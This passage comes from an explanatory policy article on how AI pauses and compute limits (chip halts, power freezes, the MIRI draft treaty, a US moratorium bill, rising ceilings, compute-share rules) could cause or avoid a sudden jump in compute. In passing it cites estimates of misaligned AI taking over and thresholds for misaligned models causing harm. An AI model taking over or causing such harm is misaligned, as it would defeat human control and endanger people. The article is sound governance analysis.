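Many people would also start from a lower risk than 75 percent. Gan cites a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety of a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the risk without a pause were 10 percent, the 12-month pause with useless safety research would lower it to about 8.8 percent. If doubling the speed quadrupled the danger of new steps, the same pause would raise the risk to about 10.8 percent. The break-even month and the threefold threshold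 would not change, because every hazard in the scenario shrinks by the same proportion.

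## Would restricting several inputs together prevent the jump?

Restricting several inputs together would prevent a jump in hardware if chip production were one of them. In the first year after a two-year halt on both chips and power, developers could multiply their compute by about 1.5, compared with 2.6 in an ordinary year. But a halt on chip production alone would work almost as well, and most proposals for broad limits would let chip factories keep running. Better training methods are harder to hold back than hardware, because governments would have to restrict research.

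### One slow input can be enough

If a policy freezes every input that could become binding, nothing accumulates, and when the policy ends, developers continue from where they stopped. Any input the policy leaves out accumulates instead.

For hardware, a policy can get the same result without holding everything. Because the smaller of chips and power sets usable compute, the jump is

$$J = \frac{\min(C',\ E' \times P')}{U}$$

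where C′ is the compute of the chips that companies own or can get within months, E′ × P′ is the compute that the power available within months can support, and U is the compute in use when the limit ends. The jump stays small if either term in the brackets is small. It is therefore enough to hold one input, as long as that input takes years to rebuild. Chip production qualifies, because factories need years to make up for lost output. Permission to connect finished sites does not.

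A government might still want to restrict a second input. People may get around the first limit, as they did with the US export controls on China, or the restricted input may not be the scarce one by the time the rule takes effect.

The formula leaves out methods, which would go on improving even if a policy held every chip, site and power line.

### Two years without chips, power or both

At the growth rates used earlier, a two-year freeze on power alone lets owners double their compute with better chips, and then allows a jump of up to 3.4 times. A two-year halt on chip production alone allows a jump of 1.6 times in the first year.

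Now suppose a government halts both. Owners have no new chips to install, so compute stays at 1 during the halt. In the first year after it ends, factories add 0.62 to the stock of chips, but builders and utilities working at their old pace add only 0.46 to the power supply. About a quarter of the new chips have to wait for electricity, so compute reaches about 1.5.

| Two-year halt on | Compute in use at the end (start = 1) | What becomes possible | Multiple |
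|---|---|---|---|
| Power, with sites built but not connected | 2.0 | 6.8 as fast as utilities can connect them | 3.4 |
| Power, with no sites built | 2.0 | 4.0 after one year | 2.0 |
| Chip production | 1 | 1.6 after one year | 1.6 |
| Chip production and power | 1 | 1.5 after one year | 1.5 |
| *No limit, one ordinary year* | | | *2.6* |

If engineers kept improving chip designs during a halt on both, the multiple would be about 2.1, still below an ordinary year's growth.

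Adding a chip halt to a power freeze cuts the possible jump from 3.4x to 1.5x and stops compute from doubling during the freeze. A chip halt alone already limits the jump to 1.6x, so the power freeze is mainly useful as a safeguard against smuggled or hoarded chips, which can't run without electricity.

### Caps on use, while chips accumulate

The most detailed plan for limiting several inputs together is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It sets out a 15-article draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. The team reasons that capability grows with both compute and better algorithms, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other.

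The treaty would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP, about a five-hundredth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. Runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 1e23 FLOP. Within 120 days, owners would have to place every cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor how the chips were used.

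The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, chip manufacturing and more efficient chips. None of its articles limits power or the construction of data centres.

Chip production could continue, with inspectors tracking each chip from the factory to a declared site. The number of chips that accumulate would therefore depend on a clause that lets the treaty's Executive Council cap annual production. The clause is meant to allow countries to replace old chips and expand modestly, but to prevent a stockpile that a country could use after leaving the treaty. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and it decides by consensus, so either could block a cap.

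The clause would make a large difference. Without a production cap, and with chip designs frozen by the research ban, the stock of compute would grow about 1.9 times a year, or about 3.4 times in two years, if factories kept expanding output at the old pace. If the council allowed 10 percent growth a year, the stock would grow only 1.2 times over the same two years.

The gap between the training developers are allowed to do and the training they could do would also be wide from the first day. Amazon's New Carlisle site alone could deliver about 1,100 times the treaty's limit in two months. Most of that gap would not take developers beyond existing models, some of which were trained with hundreds of times the limit and could stay in use. The dangerous part of the jump is the part beyond the largest pre-treaty models, and its size is closer to the growth in the chip stock.

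Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 open letter, proposes a different combination in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would put hard caps on the computation used to train AI systems and on the computation used to run them. Laws would set the caps, and security features built into the chips would enforce them. He would add strict liability for developers of the most dangerous systems, and regulation that tightens as risk rises.

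Unlike a cap on training, a cap on running models would slow AI systems doing research during a takeoff even if developers had already trained them. But neither cap limits the number of chips, the power supply or research into methods.

The size of Aguirre's overhang would depend on how the locks worked. If an authority could raise the cap by sending chips a new licence, every chip in the world could become available for larger runs on the same day. If manufacturers fixed the cap permanently, old chips would stay limited after the law changed, and a jump could come only as fast as factories made unlocked ones. A permanent lock would also prevent governments from relaxing the rule for good reasons. Neither kind of lock is ready, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip security able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop.

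*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines several tools to restrict one input, compute. It includes caps and licences built into the chips, a global chip registry with identity checks on buyers, and legal controls on exports and production. The paper compares these three parts to the legs of a tripod, which falls if one is missing. Power, sites and research remain unrestricted, and chips keep accumulating unless governments use production quotas to stop them.

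To offset better methods, Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute. This would keep models from improving during the pause, but it would enlarge the overhang. If the cap started at 1e25 FLOP and methods became three times as efficient each year, the cap would be about 1.1e24 after two years, and the best permitted model would be no better than at the start. If the cap then ended, developers would have 6.8 times the hardware and methods nine times as efficient, for a jump of about 61 times, compared with 6.8 under a fixed cap. The MIRI treaty's thresholds can also fall, so it would have the same problem if methods kept improving despite its research ban.

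### Limits on building data centres and chips

The proposed US *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would restrict construction and exports together. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S.4214 on 25 March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June. The Associated Press thought the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

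The Senate text halts the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks built for at least 20 kilowatts. It does not define upgrading, but it counts server racks as part of a data centre, so replacing old racks with better ones would probably be illegal. That would stop owners from doubling their compute this way during a two-year freeze on power.

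As news reports described, the bill would also forbid exports of chips and computers for AI data centres, or for training or deploying AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Without this ban, companies could send the chips they could not install at home to data centres abroad.

The bar has a gap, however, because it does not require a foreign country to have a moratorium. The country's laws need only be comparable to the permanent safeguards that the bill demands, such as government review of AI products before release and protection for workers. A country that passed such safeguards before Congress did could import American chips and build data centres while construction in the United States stayed frozen.

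Under the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, developers could still train models of any size in existing data centres and move machines from serving customers to training, although Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, calls the bill a pause to the development of AI. Chipmakers could also keep producing chips, but the export bar would leave them few places to sell. They would then either store chips or cut output, depending on how long they expected the moratorium to last.

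The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed the safeguards and expressly terminated it. New sites would then need the consent of affected communities and could not raise consumers' electricity bills or receive subsidies, so they would probably open slowly.

In April 2026, an advocate of a halt published a more drastic proposal to get rid of AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would shut down much of the work of the leading AI hardware companies, buy out their owners, and pay people to hand in chips, perhaps at well above the market price. An international agreement would let countries check on one another and prevent anyone from rebuilding the industry. This proposal goes furthest towards removing the hardware stock. Power stations and empty data centres would remain, but they would be useless to AI developers without chips.

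| Proposal | What it holds | What it leaves growing | What would wait at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty, no production cap | Run size, chip use, research | Chips, power, sites | Chips connected and running, about 3.4 times as many after two years |
| MIRI draft treaty, with production cap | Run size, chip use, research, chip output | Power, sites | Existing chips and a modest addition |
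| Senate bill S.4214 | US data centres, chip exports | Chip production, research, run size, building in countries with comparable laws | Unsold or stored chips, better methods not yet tried at larger scale |
| Aguirre's caps | Run size, speed of running models | Chips, power, sites, research | All the chips, unless the locks are permanent |
| Compute Pause Button | Run size, chip use, perhaps chip output | Power, sites, research | Better methods, and chips if there are no quotas |
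| Dismantling the supply chain | Chips and the means of making them | Power, research into methods | Better methods, with few machines to use them on |

Only dismantling and the treaty with a production cap would reliably keep the hardware jump small. Only the treaty restricts research into training methods.

### How many governments must agree

Some inputs have far fewer suppliers than others. *Building the Pause Button*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international halt, traces the most advanced chips to a few firms. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, the German company Zeiss makes the optics for those machines, and the Taiwanese company TSMC produces about 90 percent of the chips. The Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan and the United States together could therefore stop most production. But SMIC in China can already make AI chips with older equipment,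 though at low yields, so a lasting halt would also need China's consent.

Limits on power would involve many more governments. Utilities and regulators everywhere would have to refuse power to AI companies while still supplying factories and homes, and American states and towns make many of these decisions themselves. Leaving power out of the treaty would do little harm if the Executive Council capped chip production, because a power freeze adds little to a halt on chips. Without a production cap, leaving power out would make the treaty's overhang larger.

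Even a limit on chips needs more than a few willing countries. PauseAI doesn't expect any country to pause alone, because that country would bear the economic cost while everyone shared the benefit. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China made a deal that nobody enforced elsewhere, another country would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. They expect most states to join if the US and China do, in return for security and access to AI infrastructure. For Taiwan, they suggest a special arrangement like the one that lets international inspectors into its nuclear plants.

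### Holding back research

Every limit on hardware gets weaker if training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about two years to carry out 1e24 operations, which is why they allow unmonitored clusters up to that size. If methods improved 3x a year for five years, a training run that now takes 1e24 operations could be matched with 4e21, or about three days on the same chips. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary consumer computers.

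Scher and colleagues therefore think a research ban is unavoidable, although they say such bans are normally a bad idea. They estimate that the leading AI companies together have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to building frontier models. Governments could interview these people, track where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

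The number of people involved is much larger outside the leading companies. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the treaty's limits on chip research would affect companies that employ about a million. Millions more know the basics of the field. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might work unnoticed on a different approach to AI. PauseAI also considers software harder to control than hardware, because people can copy it easily.

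Past attempts to control research have a mixed record. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act made information about nuclear weapons secret in the United States from the moment someone produced it. Scher and colleagues also cite the rules that treated encryption as a weapon for export purposes until 1996. But PGP, a popular encryption program, spread around the world from 1991 despite those rules. AI methods resemble encryption software more than bomb designs, because anyone with a computer can try them at small scale.

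A ban on human research would also leave a gap if companies could use existing models to do the same work. Scher and colleagues focused their treaty on controlling training because they thought the models of the time were not capable enough to advance the field much, but coding agents have since become ordinary tools in AI research. Closing the gap by inspecting what models do would be far more intrusive than counting chips. Aguirre's cap on running models would partly close it by slowing the models down.

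A hardware limit also makes the unrestricted inputs more attractive. A lab that can't buy more chips has money to spend on researchers, though the evidence on how well researchers can replace compute is weak. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that chips with built-in enforcement could lead governments and companies to switch to makers in countries such as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel. A lock that covered only American chips would then become less effective each year. The MIRI treaty is meant to prevent such shifts through broad definitions that cover alternative kinds of AI, chips from any maker and clusters spread over several sites, but each extension adds people and machines for inspectors to watch.

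### Costs to ordinary computing

A limit on AI chips would not have to stop the production of phones and laptops. Inspectors can recognise AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised arithmetic units, as Scher and colleagues point out. The treaty would leave members free to trade other advanced chips among themselves. But its definition of a monitored cluster is broad enough to include every supercomputer, so weather services and university laboratories would have inspectors in their machine rooms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of AI may also be too broad.

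Dismantling would cost much more. Scher and colleagues price 16 H100s at about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, buying back the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost about $625 billion. Newer chips cost less per unit of computing, but chipmakers have sold many more since then, and the estimate excludes factories, data centres and lost income.

The advocate of dismantling replies that consumers would give up little except AI, since phones and laptops have improved only slowly in recent years. But if governments banned only AI chips, TSMC would keep its lines busy with phone processors and could easily switch them back. If governments closed the lines, recovery could take a decade or more, but the rest of the electronics industry would lose the factories that supply it.

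Scher and colleagues considered closing the supply chain and decided against it. They acknowledge that a country with working chips could break out quickly, leaving others little time to stop it, but they are optimistic about inspections and want people to keep the benefits of existing models. They also concede that the treaty would cost industry and investors money, give up useful advances and end America's lead in AI. They mainly argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify these losses. A reader who thinks the risk is far lower, or who expects the treaty to fail, has much less reason to accept them.

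### Would a broad limit last?

A joint limit that costs more people more money will have more opponents, and could be more likely to end suddenly. It also has more parts that can fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a limit consists of four rules, on run size, chips, data centres and research, and that each has an independent 10 percent chance of collapsing in any year. If the collapse of one brings down the rest, as the tripod comparison implies, the joint limit has a 43 percent chance of lasting two years, compared with 81 percent for a single rule.

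If the rules back one another up, so that large new runs can't resume until all four have collapsed, the chance of that happening within two years is only about one in 800. The real chance is higher, because a single election or international crisis could end all four rules at once. Still, a broad limit doesn't have to be fragile if its parts can work separately. For example, if a research ban failed while a halt on chip production held, progress would come gradually through better methods rather than through a jump in hardware.

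The effect also depends on which restriction ends first. If governments let chip factories reopen but keep the freeze on power and data centre sites, chips would pile up. After one year at the factories' old output, about 38 percent of the world's chips would have no electricity. If the freeze on power ended first, empty sites would accumulate instead, and the later recovery would still have to wait for the factories. Chipmakers would have a strong interest in getting their own restriction lifted first.

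The MIRI treaty includes several safeguards against a sudden end. It has no expiry date, and its governing council can amend it only by consensus. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment during that time. If it tries to build superintelligence after leaving, other countries may sabotage or bomb the project, though only as a last resort. These rules are meant to prevent a country from leaving with an overhang.

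They would work best against small countries. If the United States or China left, the other could threaten force, but that would be as hard to believe as the threat to destroy data centres under Plan A. Either country could also veto a surprise inspection of its own sites, because such inspections need the council's consensus. The paper relies on each country's intelligence services to fill that gap. It also mentions stronger measures that the draft leaves out, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or hardware locks that would stop chips from working unless several countries renewed a licence.

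Supporters also respond to the objection that a broad limit asks too much of governments. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist yet, and propose starting with joint declarations and information sharing, then moving to tested inspections and finally to binding limits. They argue that waiting makes the task harder because chips spread and models improve. The advocate of dismantling adds that governments that delay may have to choose between mass surveillance and bombing data centres.

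Supporters of restricting inputs in stages play down a drawback. If governments cap the size of training runs years before they can agree to cap chip production, the early stages create the stock of chips that the final stage is supposed to prevent. A production cap can stop that stock from growing, but it can't remove chips already made.

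## Can a limit be lifted without a jump?

A government can lift a limit on AI training without a jump if it releases the accumulated compute over several years. After a two-year cap on run size, a release spread over about four years would keep the largest runs growing at close to the early-2020s rate of fivefold a year. Other designs restrict what companies do with their hardware without limiting the hardware itself. All of these designs fail if the limit collapses, because the chips are already running and a company could move them to research within weeks.

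### How limits end

AI Impacts lists several ways a ceiling on training could disappear. These ways differ in how much warning there would be and in who would control what happens next.

| How the limit ends | Warning | Who could slow the release |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date passes and nobody renews the limit | Months or years | Legislators, if they have agreed on a successor rule |
| A condition is met | Some, if people can see it approaching | Whoever wrote the condition |
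| The government repeals it | Months for a statute, perhaps none for an executive order | The government |
| A court strikes it down | The lawsuit is public, but the date of the ruling is not | The court, if it delays the effect of its ruling |
| A rival pulls ahead | Little | Probably nobody, since the government wants speed |

Advance notice of a cap's end helps developers as well as regulators. A lab that knows the expiry date can reserve machines and have a large run ready to start that day, much as the Soviet Union was ready to test nuclear weapons when it left the testing moratorium. A cap that expires on a known date with no rule to follow it could therefore produce the sharpest jump. AI Impacts advises governments to decide in advance what comes after a cap. It would prefer a cap that rises gradually, or safety audits of each training run, to a cap that simply ends.

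Many limits on data centres last until a condition is met. The Texas pause on grid connections lasts until the state finishes an audit, and New York's permit pause lasts until an agency finishes a study. The end date can't be fixed in advance, but anyone can follow the work's progress. Executive orders can end more abruptly, as the Texas pause on environmental permits did in November.

A rival's advance is the hardest case to plan for, because some proposals would lift the limit in response to it. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out ways for the United States to slow its own companies without a treaty. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, longer than the current lead, because Chinese labs rely partly on American models and methods.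 If China came close, the United States could speed up again. The limit would then end when the race was tightest and companies had the least time for testing.

Domestic limits are short-lived, which keeps the overhang small. One year under a cap on run size leaves an overhang of about 2.6 times, equal to an ordinary year's growth. An international deal could last much longer and let far more compute accumulate, and Gan's model of agreements suggests that governments would also have less time to respond as the deal went on.

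### A ceiling that rises on a schedule

Suppose a government caps training runs at 5e26 FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4. After two years, developers would have 11 times as much hardware if it grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, Epoch AI's older estimate, or 6.8 times as much at the 2026 rate of 2.6. To avoid a jump, the government can publish a schedule that raises the cap until it meets the old trend in training run size and no longer limits developers.

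Hardware keeps growing during the release, so the ceiling has to rise faster than the hardware to catch up. The table shows how fast.

| Length of the release | 11x stock: growth on top of the old trend | 11x stock: total growth per year | 6.8x stock: growth on top of the old trend | 6.8x stock: total growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 11x | 36x | 6.8x | 18x |
| Two years | 3.3x | 11x | 2.6x | 6.8x |
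| Four years | 1.8x a year | 6.0x | 1.6x a year | 4.2x |

The extra growth in the two-year row is also a yearly rate. Releasing the larger stock over one year would raise the size of the largest run 36-fold in that year, which is still a jump. Releasing it over four years would mean yearly growth close to the fivefold rate that frontier training has already shown.

A government can also start from the fastest growth it is willing to accept and work out how long the release must take:

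$$n = T\,\frac{\ln g}{\ln (r/g)}$$

Here T is the length of the cap in years, g is the yearly growth factor of hardware, r is the highest yearly growth factor in run size that the government will accept, and n is the length of the release in years. If r is 5, lifting a two-year cap takes about 2.9 years if hardware grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, and about 5.7 years if it grows by a factor of 3.3. If r is no higher than g, the ceiling never catches up with the hardware, and the limit is in effect permanent.

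The schedule should move in small steps. On the 6.0-fold path, the ceiling would rise by a factor of about 1.6 each quarter, so that labs gain practice and regulators see each generation of models before the next one. Raising the ceiling only once a year would recreate the jump on a smaller scale each time.

A regulator would have to measure large training runs, using reports from developers and inspections of how they use their chips. This gets easier during the release because the ceiling rises faster than the world's stock of compute. A run at the ceiling takes up a growing share of that stock, so fewer owners could exceed the limit unnoticed. Under a fixed cap, that share shrinks as the stock grows, and more owners could do so.

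The difficulty is political, because the four-year release keeps AI companies below the old trend for six years in total. Belrose already doubted that governments would carry out a careful phase-out. A government could also make each rise in the ceiling depend on safety tests, in line with AI Impacts' preference for audits. Companies would then be less sure when the ceiling would go up, and would have more reason to lobby the people who judge the tests.

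### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

A government can limit the share of compute that companies use to make models more capable, rather than the size of training runs. The AI Futures Project proposes that frontier companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research, including training.

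Companies would go on buying chips and earning money from them. In the economist Li Gan's scenarios, a lab at full speed spends half its compute on capability research. Cutting that share to 5 percent immediately reduces research compute tenfold, but research compute then grows with the lab's total. If the total grows 2.6 times a year, research compute returns to its old level after about 2.4 years. The overhang stays at about ten times, whereas under a cap on run size it keeps growing. Minimum shares leave a larger overhang than a cap does for the first 2.4 years, and a smaller one after that.

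The wording of a promise to set aside compute matters, because a fixed amount becomes a smaller share of the total as capacity grows. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, spread over four years, to research on aligning superintelligence. Its data-centre capacity then grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity would be about 2 percent of the 2025 capacity.

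Devoting 70 percent of compute to customers would be a large change for some companies. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one frontier lab's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If spending tracks machines, that lab would have to devote about 2.6 times as much of its compute to customers, who might not want that much extra service at present prices. Anthropic has said that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, but it has also warned investors that leased infrastructure may prove poorly suited to its needs.

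Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would enforce the shares, backed by harsh penalties and protection for whistleblowers. The hardest part is telling safety research from capability research, since most projects contain some of each. The AI Futures Project avoids the question by requiring companies to publish the code and results. A company that used the safety compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But if companies must publish too much, they may keep their best methods out of safety experiments, making the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capability research, and raise the share to 25 percent once the rules worked.

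The customer share has loopholes too. A lab could sell compute to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data and sells the data back, or it could train on its customers' logs. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree to do neither. Its calculations also allow for some leakage by assuming that safety research advances capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would.

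The same proposal includes a rolling limit, under which companies may use an AI system for AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier. Each model becomes available for that research on its own date, so the backlog never exceeds nine months of progress. Auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research, and if the rule were dropped, every lab could still switch to its newest model at once.

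### The replay rule

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes a rule that stops a lab from catching up after a pause. A lab whose compute grew during the pause can follow its old path at the old speed by using a smaller share of its machines.

Suppose a lab has 1 unit of compute, spends half of it on capability research, and then stops that research for a year. If its compute quadruples in that time, it has 4 units when it resumes. On the original path it would have used 0.5 units at this stage, which is now one eighth of the total. Compute goes on growing at the same rate, so one eighth remains the right share at every later stage. The lab reaches each milestone exactly one year late and no faster than before, which is the case in which labs merely resume and recover none of the lost time. In general the share is

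$$x = \frac{x_0}{g^{T}}$$

where x₀ is the share on the original path, g the yearly growth of compute and T the length of the pause in years.

| Growth of compute | Research share after a one-year pause | Research share after a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 4x a year (Gan's scenario) | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 2.6x a year (Epoch AI, late 2026) | 19% | 7.4% |
| 2x a year | 25% | 12.5% |
| 1.4x a year | 35% | 25% |

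The rule covers only compute, so if researchers elsewhere found better methods during the pause, the lab would move faster than on its old path even with the smaller share. The regulator also has to know the old path. In a model, an equation gives it, but nobody can observe how fast a lab would have moved through stages it has not yet reached.

Gan points out that a lab under a limit on the share of its compute used for research could regain its speed by investing more. With a share of one eighth, a lab that bought four times as many chips would have as much research compute as an unrestricted lab. It would have to find paying work for the other seven eighths, but a company with many customers might manage that. Limiting the amount of research compute instead of the share would prevent this. Under either limit, auditors would have to measure the lab's total compute and check how it classified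 each use.

The rule's losses come early. In the version with the smallest losses that Gan considers, the lab spends 7.5 months on safety research alone, then gives 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety research and 39 percent to customers. Customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of their service over five years, but about half of the value over the first two. Pressure to drop the rule would therefore be greatest near the start, before most of the safety research had produced benefits.

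### Thresholds agreed in advance

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours faster innovation, would impose no limit yet. Its 2026 report on automated AI research proposes that governments and companies agree on thresholds now and act only if AI systems cross them. Companies would then move chips and staff from the riskiest automated research to serving customers, building applications, making models safer, or strengthening society's defences.

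IFP gives examples of possible thresholds without endorsing any. They include models that improve faster than a set rate, an AI system that finds an efficient attack on a widely used form of encryption, and a series of incidents in which misaligned models cause a given amount of harm. Below the thresholds, research would go on as before. IFP thinks capability could advance much faster than it does today even above them.

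The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, would write the guidelines with advice from the companies and outside evaluators. IFP does not ask anyone to commit to following them. It thinks the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce such rules within the United States, while an agreement with China would need new ways to check what data centres are doing. Power meters are one option, since training a model and running it for customers draw electricity in different patterns. However, an operator might disguise one as the other.

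A conditional limit creates no overhang if its threshold is never crossed, because companies never hold back compute. If the threshold is crossed, companies will have kept building data centres, and the shift has to take place during very rapid progress. IFP wants that construction to continue and opposes moratoria on data centres because it thinks they would weaken America's lead in AI and help its rivals. The proposal does not explain how companies would return to automated research once the danger had passed.

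### If the rule is dropped early

The size of the jump depends on the design and, for the rising ceiling, on the date.

| Design | Who must enforce it | What a company could do if the rule ended early |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling that releases an 11x stock over four years | A regulator that can measure large training runs | Start a run 6.0x larger after one year of the release, 3.3x after two, 1.8x after three |
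| Minimum shares of 70 and 25 percent | Auditors inside the companies | Use about 10x as much compute for research, at any date |
| Replay rule after a one-year pause, with compute growing 4x a year | Auditors who measure total compute and its uses | Use 4x as much compute for research, at any date |
| IFP's thresholds | Companies, under federal guidelines and the threat of lawsuits | Move back whatever compute and staff it had reassigned |

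Only the rising ceiling uses up the overhang over time. The replay rule keeps a company from using its extra compute, but the company still has that compute when the rule ends. To end the rule without a jump, a government would have to raise the research share in steps, just as it would raise a ceiling. Raising the share from one eighth back to one half over two years would double research compute each year, on top of its ordinary growth. Raising it from 5 percent back to 50 percent over the same period would more than triple research compute each year.

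These designs control permission to use machines that are already working, so none of them helps if a court or a new government removes the rule overnight. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, customers or internal use. Customer contracts and inexperience with very large runs would slow the change a little. Research might also speed up less than one would expect from the added compute, as it does in Gan's model.

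Rules that leave companies with income may at least be less likely to collapse, because a company that can sell most of its compute has less reason to fight them than one with idle data centres. The AI Futures Project adds that fixed shares apply equally to every frontier company, so a government would find it hard to use them against a company it disliked, and outsiders could more easily spot a bribe. If the rule failed anyway, other developers could still use the safety research companies had published while it lasted.
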